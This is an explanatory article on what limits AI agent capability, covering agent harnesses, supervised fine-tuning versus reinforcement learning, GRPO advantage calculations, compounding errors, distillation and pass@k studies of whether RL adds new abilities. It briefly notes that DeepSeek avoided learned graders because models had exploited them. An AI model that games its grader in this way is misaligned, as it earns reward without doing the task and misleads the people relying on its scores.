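# What limits the capability of AI agents: reinforcement learning, generalisable algorithms and scalable data

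## What an AI agent is, how it is trained, and what counts as a limit

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works in a loop. It takes an action, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action, until the task ends. Agents repair software, search the web, fill in spreadsheets and sometimes control robots. In late 2026 the strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that the length of task they can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) assembled 2,294 real software problems as a test, and the best model at the time solved 1.96% of them. Models have since passed 80% on a more reliable version of the test, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

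Researchers disagree about what keeps AI agents from becoming more capable. Much of the debate is about reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by scored trial and error. They also disagree about whether learning on one kind of task carries over to others, and whether the supply of training data can keep growing. These arguments are hard to judge without knowing what an agent does, how companies train one, and which of several claims a researcher means by "limit".

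### A bug fix, step by step

A code repository contains a software project's files and a history of every change to them. When users find a fault, they file a written report called an issue. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which a file called misc.py contains the wrong comparison operator. Suppose the code has "less than" where it needs "less than or equal to", so that a function skips the last item of every list.

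A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file such as misc.py itself. The software around it, called the harness, carries out such actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request.

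For the misc.py bug, the model would probably first ask to see the file. The harness returns the contents, and the model writes a line or two of reasoning about the comparison and then requests an edit. A more careful agent would follow the sample instructions in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which tell it to read the issue, write a test that fails because of the bug, make the fix, rerun the test, run all the project's other tests, and only then submit. Each tool request is an action and each result is an observation. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, which typically contains 15 to 50 actions for this kind of task.

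The model could not do the job in a single response because the prompt does not contain the information it needs. A repository may hold thousands of files, and *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that the agent cannot tell at the start which of them matter.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. In this example, the surroundings are the repository as it stood before the fix, an operating system and the installed tools. A task adds an objective and a grader to the environment. One simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often supports only one.

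SWE-bench scores an agent's fix by running tests, so nobody has to read the fix. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses fixes that a project's own developers had already accepted and that came with tests, which were run to confirm that they failed before the fix and passed after it. The grader reruns these tests on the agent's version of the code. A submission passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that used to work has broken. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the score. Anthropic gives the parallel case of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

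Harnesses vary a good deal. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) gives the model special tools for viewing, searching and editing files. A later offshoot, mini-SWE-agent, gives it a bare command line and lets it write its own commands, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026). The choice of harness affects results, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness. Some gains in capability come from better harnesses, with no change to the model.

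The harness also has to keep the prompt within the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Every observation makes the prompt longer. Bolin writes that when the prompt in Codex grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter one that represents what has happened so far.

### The three stages of training

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL.

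In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Repeated over enough text, this gives the model a working knowledge of grammar, facts, programming languages and what a bug report usually looks like. The text is fixed in advance, and the model takes no actions whose consequences it could learn from.

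Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same training task but changes the data to chosen examples, which for an agent are usually recorded trajectories. At each step, the model sees everything up to that point and learns to produce the reasoning and action that came next. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) drew on a pool of more than 180,000 tasks from over 3,500 repositories and used an existing model to generate the trajectories. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) stresses that a trajectory ending in a correct fix can still be a poor example, because the student model also copies its detours. In long tasks, a small mistake can also put an imitating model in a situation slightly unlike any in its examples, which makes another mistake more likely. *Agent Training & Reinforcement Learning*, an online survey, calls these compounding errors.

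In RL, the model learns from its own attempts. For example, in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a bug-fixing agent on 3,472 tasks. The model made eight attempts at a task, with at most 50 actions in each, and a full training run used 24,000 attempts. An attempt scored 1 if the final code passed tests the agent had not seen, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary form of this method, a type of policy gradient, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, so a useful search early in a failed attempt is discouraged as much as the edit that ruined it. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them.

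The order of the stages can vary. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by applying RL directly after pretraining, and according to the RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, this was enough to produce step-by-step reasoning.

### Two versions of the claim

Yao (2025), then a researcher at OpenAI, declared in the essay *The Second Half* that RL "finally generalizes". Yao divides RL into the algorithm (the rule that turns scored attempts into changes in the model), the environment, and the priors (what the system already knows when RL begins). For decades researchers worked on algorithms and took the other two as given. OpenAI then tried to turn games, websites and eventually whole computers into environments. It did well at the video game Dota and with a robotic hand, but agents that could work in one domain could not work in another. In Yao's view, these agents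 lacked the prior knowledge that comes from pretraining on language.

Pretraining alone did not fix the problem. An early agent that Yao built on the language model GPT-2 needed millions of training steps to improve at a single text-based game, and the improvement did not carry over to new games. People do better because they can think before they act. They might reason, for example, that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that there may be one in a locked chest. Yao proposes treating such reasoning as another kind of action. It helps a model pretrained on language because the model has met similar thoughts many times before, and choosing among them prepares it to choose the right action in the outside world. Classical RL theory suggests that adding thoughts should hurt, because they add options that change nothing in the outside world. Someone choosing at random between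 two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars, wins half a million on average, but adding an unlimited number of empty boxes reduces the expected winnings to nothing. In Yao's account, the priors matter most, and the algorithm may be "the most trivial part".

Yao's evidence that the recipe "generalizes" is that it now works for software engineering, creative writing, competition mathematics, operating a computer and answering long questions. This does not show that a model trained on software tasks becomes better at bookkeeping. The recipe might work everywhere and still require new tasks and graders for each domain, in which case data would remain a serious constraint. Yao also argues from hindsight, without a controlled comparison, and admits to not fully understanding why reasoning helps. One of the essay's own examples counts against generalization. An engineer at Google gets better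 at fixing problems in a codebase as she comes to know it, whereas an agent can fix many problems in the same repository without becoming more familiar with it.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can still improve a strong agent, and that imitating people cannot yield discoveries that no person has made, so they say "a new source of data is required", one that improves as the agent does. They expect agents to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data but not their own experience, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never saw.

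"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes several changes besides new training data. Agents would learn over months or years, whereas most now start afresh with each conversation. They would act on the world through software and instruments as well as dialogue, and would plan and reason in ways that need not copy human thought. Their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or resting heart rate for a health agent. At present, a person often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, and cannot reward a strategy whose merits they fail to see.

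Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. This is good evidence that a system can learn from experience to go well beyond its human examples. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the human proofs came first and because a proof checker always gives a clear result, which is rare in workplaces. Silver and Sutton themselves note that the game-playing systems of the 2010s never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems.

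Their definition of RL is also very broad, covering any adaptation by trial and error, including adaptation within the prompt that doesn't change the model's weights. An agent that reads a failed test and tries a different edit qualifies. The thesis that agents need RL is much easier to accept under this definition than if RL means a stage of training.

The two accounts disagree about pretraining. Yao thinks it supplies the most important ingredient. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that intends to do without it, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by its investors Huang and Lin. The less radical goal in the 2025 paper is to combine an agent's own discoveries with the breadth that human data made possible.

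### What "limit" can mean

A necessary condition is something without which capability cannot pass a certain point. Silver and Sutton make this kind of claim about a new source of data. A binding limit is the constraint that, if eased, would raise capability most at present. Barber and Denain come close to naming one when they call creating tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", because without good ones much of the computing power spent on RL may be wasted. Other constraints are brakes, which slow progress without capping it. Silver and Sutton mention drug development, where trials take time however well the drug is designed.

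A toy calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an agent scores 6 for reinforcement learning, 3 for transfer (how far its learning carries over to new tasks) and 8 for data. Its capability might equal the lowest of these scores or their product. The two columns use different units, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

| Scores (RL, transfer, data) | Capability as the minimum | Capability as the product |
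|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 8 (starting point) | 3 | 144 |
| 7, 3, 8 | 3 | 168 |
| 6, 4, 8 | 4 | 192 |
| 6, 3, 9 | 3 | 162 |
| 6, 0, 8 | 0 | 0 |

All three inputs are necessary under both rules, because a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Transfer is also the binding limit under both, because an extra point there adds the most. But under the minimum rule, work on RL or data achieves nothing until transfer improves. Under the product rule, improving any input helps, and a gain in one can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, if transfer fell from 3 to 2, raising RL from 6 to 9 would restore the original 144.

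Prices complicate the product case. If a point of transfer cost three times as much as a point of RL, the same money would buy a gain of 16 through transfer or 24 through RL, and a laboratory would sensibly spend it on RL. Whether a constraint binds therefore depends on the cost of easing it as well as the scarcity of the input. A brake affects only how long the agent takes to reach a given level. If transfer improved by one point a year instead of two, the agent would take two years to get from 3 to 5 instead of one.

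In real training, an input is sometimes at or near zero. A model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from RL on it, and the RLHF Book reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become workable only with the pretrained models of about 2024 onwards, because earlier ones were too weak. Such cases are good evidence that an input is necessary, but they cannot show which rule is closer to the truth, because both rules predict failure at zero. Testing that requires increasing an input that is already plentiful, holding the scarce one fixed, and seeing whether capability changes.

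## What reinforcement learning adds to learning from examples

An agent can learn to fix bugs by copying recorded fixes, or through reinforcement learning, by attempting fixes and being scored on each one. Copying works well enough that *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes it as a dominant way to improve open-source agents. Reinforcement learning can therefore limit what agents can do only if they learn something from scored attempts that they cannot learn from examples, or learn it more efficiently.

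### Three meanings of the term

Researchers use "reinforcement learning" for a problem, for a family of algorithms and for a stage of training. The problem concerns a policy, the rule that determines how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. In a language-model agent, the weights determine the policy. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the grader gives it a reward, and the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, write this objective for agents as:

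J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here θ is the weights, τ is a trajectory that the policy produces, and R(τ) is the total reward for that trajectory. E is the average over all possible trajectories, each counted according to its probability. If an agent fixes a bug in two attempts out of eight, the estimate of J for that task is 0.25.

RL algorithms tackle this problem by trying actions, observing rewards and adjusting the policy. The RL stage of a model's training is when a developer runs such an algorithm.

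Reinforcement learning (RL) can mean the problem of maximising expected reward or the algorithms used to solve it. The claim that agents need RL is close to trivial in the first sense, because anyone who wants an agent to succeed at tasks wants a high expected reward. Whether agents need the algorithms is contested. In *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) distinguish the two and look for cases where a language model can solve the problem without the algorithms.

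### From scores to changes in the weights

Most RL for language models follows a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises expected reward fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the weights that would make that action more likely. A(τ) is the advantage, which in its simplest form is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. The training program calculates how to make each action more likely, multiplies that change by how much better or worse than average the whole attempt was, and adds up the results.

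The formula can be computed from attempts and their scores, without knowing how the environment works. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights. Subtracting the average reward from each reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing the expected direction of the update.

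*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for imitation, or behaviour cloning. Training with it raises the average log-probability of the tokens in a teacher's responses, weighting every token in a response equally. This is roughly a policy gradient in which the teacher made the attempts and every advantage is 1. In RL, the model makes the attempts itself, and advantages can be negative.

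To calculate an advantage, the training program needs an average to compare with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict rewards, and this model is usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek's researchers designed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a simpler alternative. It makes a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the advantage of attempt i as:

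Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times. Two attempts pass and get a reward of 1 each, and six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The standard deviation here averages the squared deviations over all eight attempts, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven instead would give advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54.

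| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Under this formula, eight failures teach the model nothing because every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A single success among seven failures gets a large positive advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. GRPO also limits the size of each update by not rewarding changes that move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. DeepSeek's version adds a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model.

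A model therefore learns most from groups of attempts with mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested this by training small agents only on the tasks where their scores varied most. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, PPO training became unstable after about 100 steps when it used every task. Keeping only the 75% of tasks with the most varied scores delayed this to 140 steps, and keeping only 50% prevented it. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that on hard problems most attempts score 0, so the group gives little guidance. Imitation can help here by improving a model enough that it sometimes succeeds.

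### Compounding errors

The argument that agents need RL has three premises:

1. An agent that learns by imitation drifts into situations its examples never covered, and its errors compound.
2. Examples cap the learner at the level of its teacher.
3. Only scored attempts can correct the learner's own mistakes.

People often support the claim about compounding with a short calculation. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find the length of task that an agent completes half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p) for a step accuracy of p. That gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. But the calculation applies equally to an agent trained with RL, so it is an argument for making agents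 reliable by any training method.

The problem specific to imitation is drift, in which one mistake takes the agent into situations the expert never met, where it may make more. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes, on average, over a task of T steps. The bound grows with the square of the task's length because there are T chances for a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a first mistake can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, whereas an agent whose mistakes had no further effects would make 0.1 on average.

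The bound describes a worst case, and language agents often do better. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 56.8% of later errors in its test runs. On average, they recovered from 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. A single error therefore doesn't have to end a task, at least where the agent can undo it.

Sinha and colleagues got less encouraging results from a deliberately simple test. They gave models a list of words with number values and asked them, turn after turn, to look up a word and add its value to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at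 turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Versions of Qwen3 that had learned through RL to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. But these models also do not see their reasoning from earlier turns, and this may explain their accuracy, since deleting earlier turns helped the non-reasoning models as well. The experiment cannot establish which explanation is right.

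How quickly errors compound also depends on the learner and the setting. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with task length under behaviour cloning, and compared this with earlier work that found little growth when the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. The strong growth probably comes more from the learner's inability to fully represent that policy than from a shortage of examples. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that for such a learner any objective like next-token prediction must amplify error at least in proportion to task length. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors can grow exponentially in continuous control, where a robot arm's movement can be off by any small amount,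 but tend to be milder where the learner picks from separate options, as a language model does.

Even severe drift can be remedied without rewards. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. The process then repeats. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u extra mistakes in total, the bound falls from T²ε to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 3, that is 0.3 extra mistakes instead of 10. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to train an agent on the situations its own actions lead to, but this training does not have to use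 RL.

### The teacher's ceiling

In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported results for R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning partly because, they argued, human examples cap a model's performance and often leave out steps such as checking one's work. They started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and applied the GRPO algorithm without fine-tuning the model first. At each step, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Simple rules checked whether each answer was correct and followed the required format. The researchers avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them.

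On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and more often checked its work and tried alternatives, although it had been given no examples of this. Researchers disagree about whether RL created these skills or made existing ones more dependable.

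DeepSeek-V3 started from the same pretrained model but went through more conventional fine-tuning and RL, so it allows a rough comparison of training methods. R1, the final model, combined both approaches.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
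| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

Performance in mathematics improved enormously, but on agent tasks, bug fixing barely improved and code editing got far worse. DeepSeek attributed the bug-fixing result to doing little RL on software engineering, because the tests took so long to run. R1-Zero also mixed languages, and its output was hard to read.

The starting model also mattered a great deal. Its training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have been trained on worked reasoning before RL began. To control for this, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole effect to worked reasoning in the training data.

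In distillation, a weaker model learns by imitating a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6% on the AIME. The same base model scored only 47.0% when trained directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and it also trailed on science questions and programming. The distilled model still scored below R1's 79.8%, as one would expect if teachers limit their students. Distillation can be the better choice for a developer with access to a stronger model, but someone must first build that model, and a developer at the frontier has none to copy.

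Filtering the examples can also raise the ceiling on what a model learns from them. In rejection sampling, a model makes many attempts, a grader discards the failures, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest. If two of eight attempts pass, a model that succeeds 25% of the time trains only on successes. Each pass gets a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0, where GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58. If the model makes fresh attempts after every small update, this is essentially a policy gradient without the average score subtracted. Rejection sampling is therefore on the border between imitation and RL, because it trains the model to copy examples but uses scores to select them.

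The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how R1's training used all these methods in turn. DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, ran RL on reasoning tasks, and then used rejection sampling to help assemble about 800,000 samples for another round of fine-tuning. A final RL stage covered both reasoning and general tasks. The early checkpoints show what each method contributed. After training on the first small set of examples, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6%) but did worse on the AIME (59.0% against 77.9%). RL on reasoning tasks then raised its AIME score to 74.0%.

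Some of RL's advantage over imitation comes from poor examples. *CARL* (2026) found that RL beat supervised fine-tuning on planning tasks and offered two reasons: the examples often contained a final plan without the reasoning behind it, and they gave only one valid plan where several existed. Better examples would weaken both reasons, but a grader that accepts any valid plan removes the need to write them.

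### Correcting the agent's own mistakes

An expert can correct a learner's mistakes without scoring its attempts, as in DAgger, and a similar approach works for language agents. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compared ways of distilling a teacher into a student, varying whether the teacher or the student reached each situation and which of them chose the action there. The researchers then restarted the trained students from 100 histories per benchmark in which the original student had already gone wrong. Students recovered best if they had trained on the teacher's actions in situations the students themselves had reached. Students trained only on the teacher's actions in situations the teacher had reached recovered about as well as students trained on their own actions in their own situations. They did better than those students when starting a task from the beginning.

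Examples can also teach agents to recover from mistakes if they include mistakes and recoveries. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trained agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, compared two sets of 1,200 trajectories covering the same 12 tasks. One set contained flawless expert work, and the other contained a teacher's successful attempts with its failed steps and recoveries left in. Agents trained on the second set made fewer faulty calls and finished more tasks. Hiding the failed steps from the training signal also taught recovery, without teaching the model to copy the errors. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes another method, Agent-R, which searches for successful branches and joins them to failed ones to make examples of changing course.

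RL also improves recovery from errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 191 partial trajectories that ended in a failed tool call and gave each to a model before and after RL. The model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time after RL, compared with 27.2% before. The comparison is clean because both versions faced the same mistakes, but a model trained on examples of recovery would have been a stronger baseline than the model before RL.

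RL can work without someone who knows the right action. Correcting a 50-step bug fix with a DAgger-style method may require an expert's answer at every step, while RL needs only one run of the tests at the end. A single pass or fail contains far less information than 50 corrections, so RL usually needs many more attempts. Those extra attempts are worthwhile when good experts are scarce or don't exist, and tests are easy to run.

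### Improvement by prompting alone

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's method, PromptPO, searches for good policies without changing the language model's weights. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the possible situations, actions and rewards in a task, and asked it to write ten candidate policies as Python programs. They ran the programs, gave the model the best one and its results, and asked for better versions. PromptPO matched or beat the best of the standard RL algorithms they tried in 15 of 19 environments. In 14 it also needed substantially fewer interactions with the environment, and in 11 of those it needed less than a tenth as many.

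The environments included mazes, robot arms, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. PromptPO did poorly on most tasks that required fine control of the forces at a robot's joints. In two grid worlds, the agent had to visit hidden cells in the right order before reaching the goal. Both PromptPO and the RL algorithms failed at this, but PromptPO succeeded once the researchers explained the rule.

These results show that trial and error can produce a good policy without an RL algorithm, but they are weaker evidence that language agents don't need an RL stage. The algorithms compared with Gemini started from random policies, while Gemini could use what it had learned in training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill intended this difference, but they had to draw a new maze after Gemini reproduced one layout from public documentation. The experiment also used a finished Gemini model, so it cannot show whether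 developers could have built one that capable without RL. In addition, a short program that steers a ball through a maze is much easier to write than one that repairs unfamiliar software.

### From mathematics to agents

R1-Zero answered each question in one go, whereas an agent acts many times and must respond to the results. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used PPO and GRPO to train small language models to act as agents in simple games, and performance often rose and then collapsed. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases, which the researchers called the "Echo Trap". Scores became more uniform well before performance fell. In one run on Frozen Lake, the spread of scores dropped sharply at step 40 and the average score collapsed at step 90. Rewarding only success also failed to keep the reasoning accurate, and models sometimes described a game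 state that did not exist. The main experiments on the games used models with half a billion parameters, so larger models may be less prone to these failures.

*OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a later version of GRPO that removes a bias that can favour longer answers. The paper also proposes its own replacement for the rule that limits each update.

In 2025 it was unclear how far RL on complete tasks had contributed to commercial agents. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* examined OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It interpreted the description to mean that RL had made the model more reliable at component tasks, such as using a browser, and that prompting and longer running times had let the model combine these tasks into a long piece of work. If so, RL had not yet taught such agents to do a whole job. By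 2026, however, Li, Wang and colleagues were applying RL to entire bug fixes.

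## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Reinforcement learning (RL) made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics. RL may have taught the model to solve problems it previously couldn't, or it may have made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve occasionally. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening. If RL only sharpens, pretraining limits what an agent can do, and more RL will bring agents closer to that limit without raising it.

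### Pass@k and curves that cross

To separate the two explanations, researchers take the model as it was before RL, called the base model, and give it many attempts at each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for a set of tasks:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

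*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) plots this formula for two problems to show how training can raise one score while lowering another. Suppose a base model solves each problem 1% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

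The curves cross at 69 attempts. RL makes the model 45 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve one of the two tasks.

In a real experiment, the probability p that one attempt succeeds is unknown, so researchers estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeed. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). An agent that fixes a bug in two of eight attempts has an estimated pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

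### The evidence for sharpening

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that real curves cross in this way. They compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two sets of visual problems, with k, the number of attempts, usually reaching 128, 256 or 1,024. The RL models solved more problems at small k, but the base models caught up at large k and usually passed them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and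 no others.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO and followed both scores as training went on.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
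| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL improves results at one attempt far more than it worsens them at 256. One of the six RL algorithms compared, Reinforce++, even scored about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. The data better support the claim that RL adds little to the range of problems a model can solve than the claim that it narrows that range. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect new abilities when a stronger teacher supplies them.

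GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other tasks keeps changing the weights, which may make the rare solution even rarer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

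How many problems a model can still solve with many attempts after reinforcement learning depends on the training method. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that GRPO gave the best single-attempt score but fell below the base model at 512 attempts. Another method learned only from failures, by making wrong answers less likely, and its lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), plain GRPO raised a small model's pass@256 on three years of AIME problems from 57.8% to 60.0%. Adding guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems raised it to 70.0%.

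### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. In 2025, NVIDIA published ProRL, a training recipe designed to test this. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and uses GRPO with several changes that keep the model exploring over a long run, such as periodically replacing the reference copy that the model must stay close to. NVIDIA's researchers reported that the trained model solved some tasks on which its starting model did poorly no matter how many times it tried, including puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they also found tasks on which the range of problems the model could solve stopped growing.

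*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included NVIDIA researchers, then tested the released ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some puzzles. On hard graph colouring, ProRL's first version solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version still beat the starting model at the largest number of attempts tried. ProRL's claim is therefore true of some tasks but does not describe the training's effect in general.

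*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used one of those puzzles, BoxNet, but with different models. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, both rose: pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

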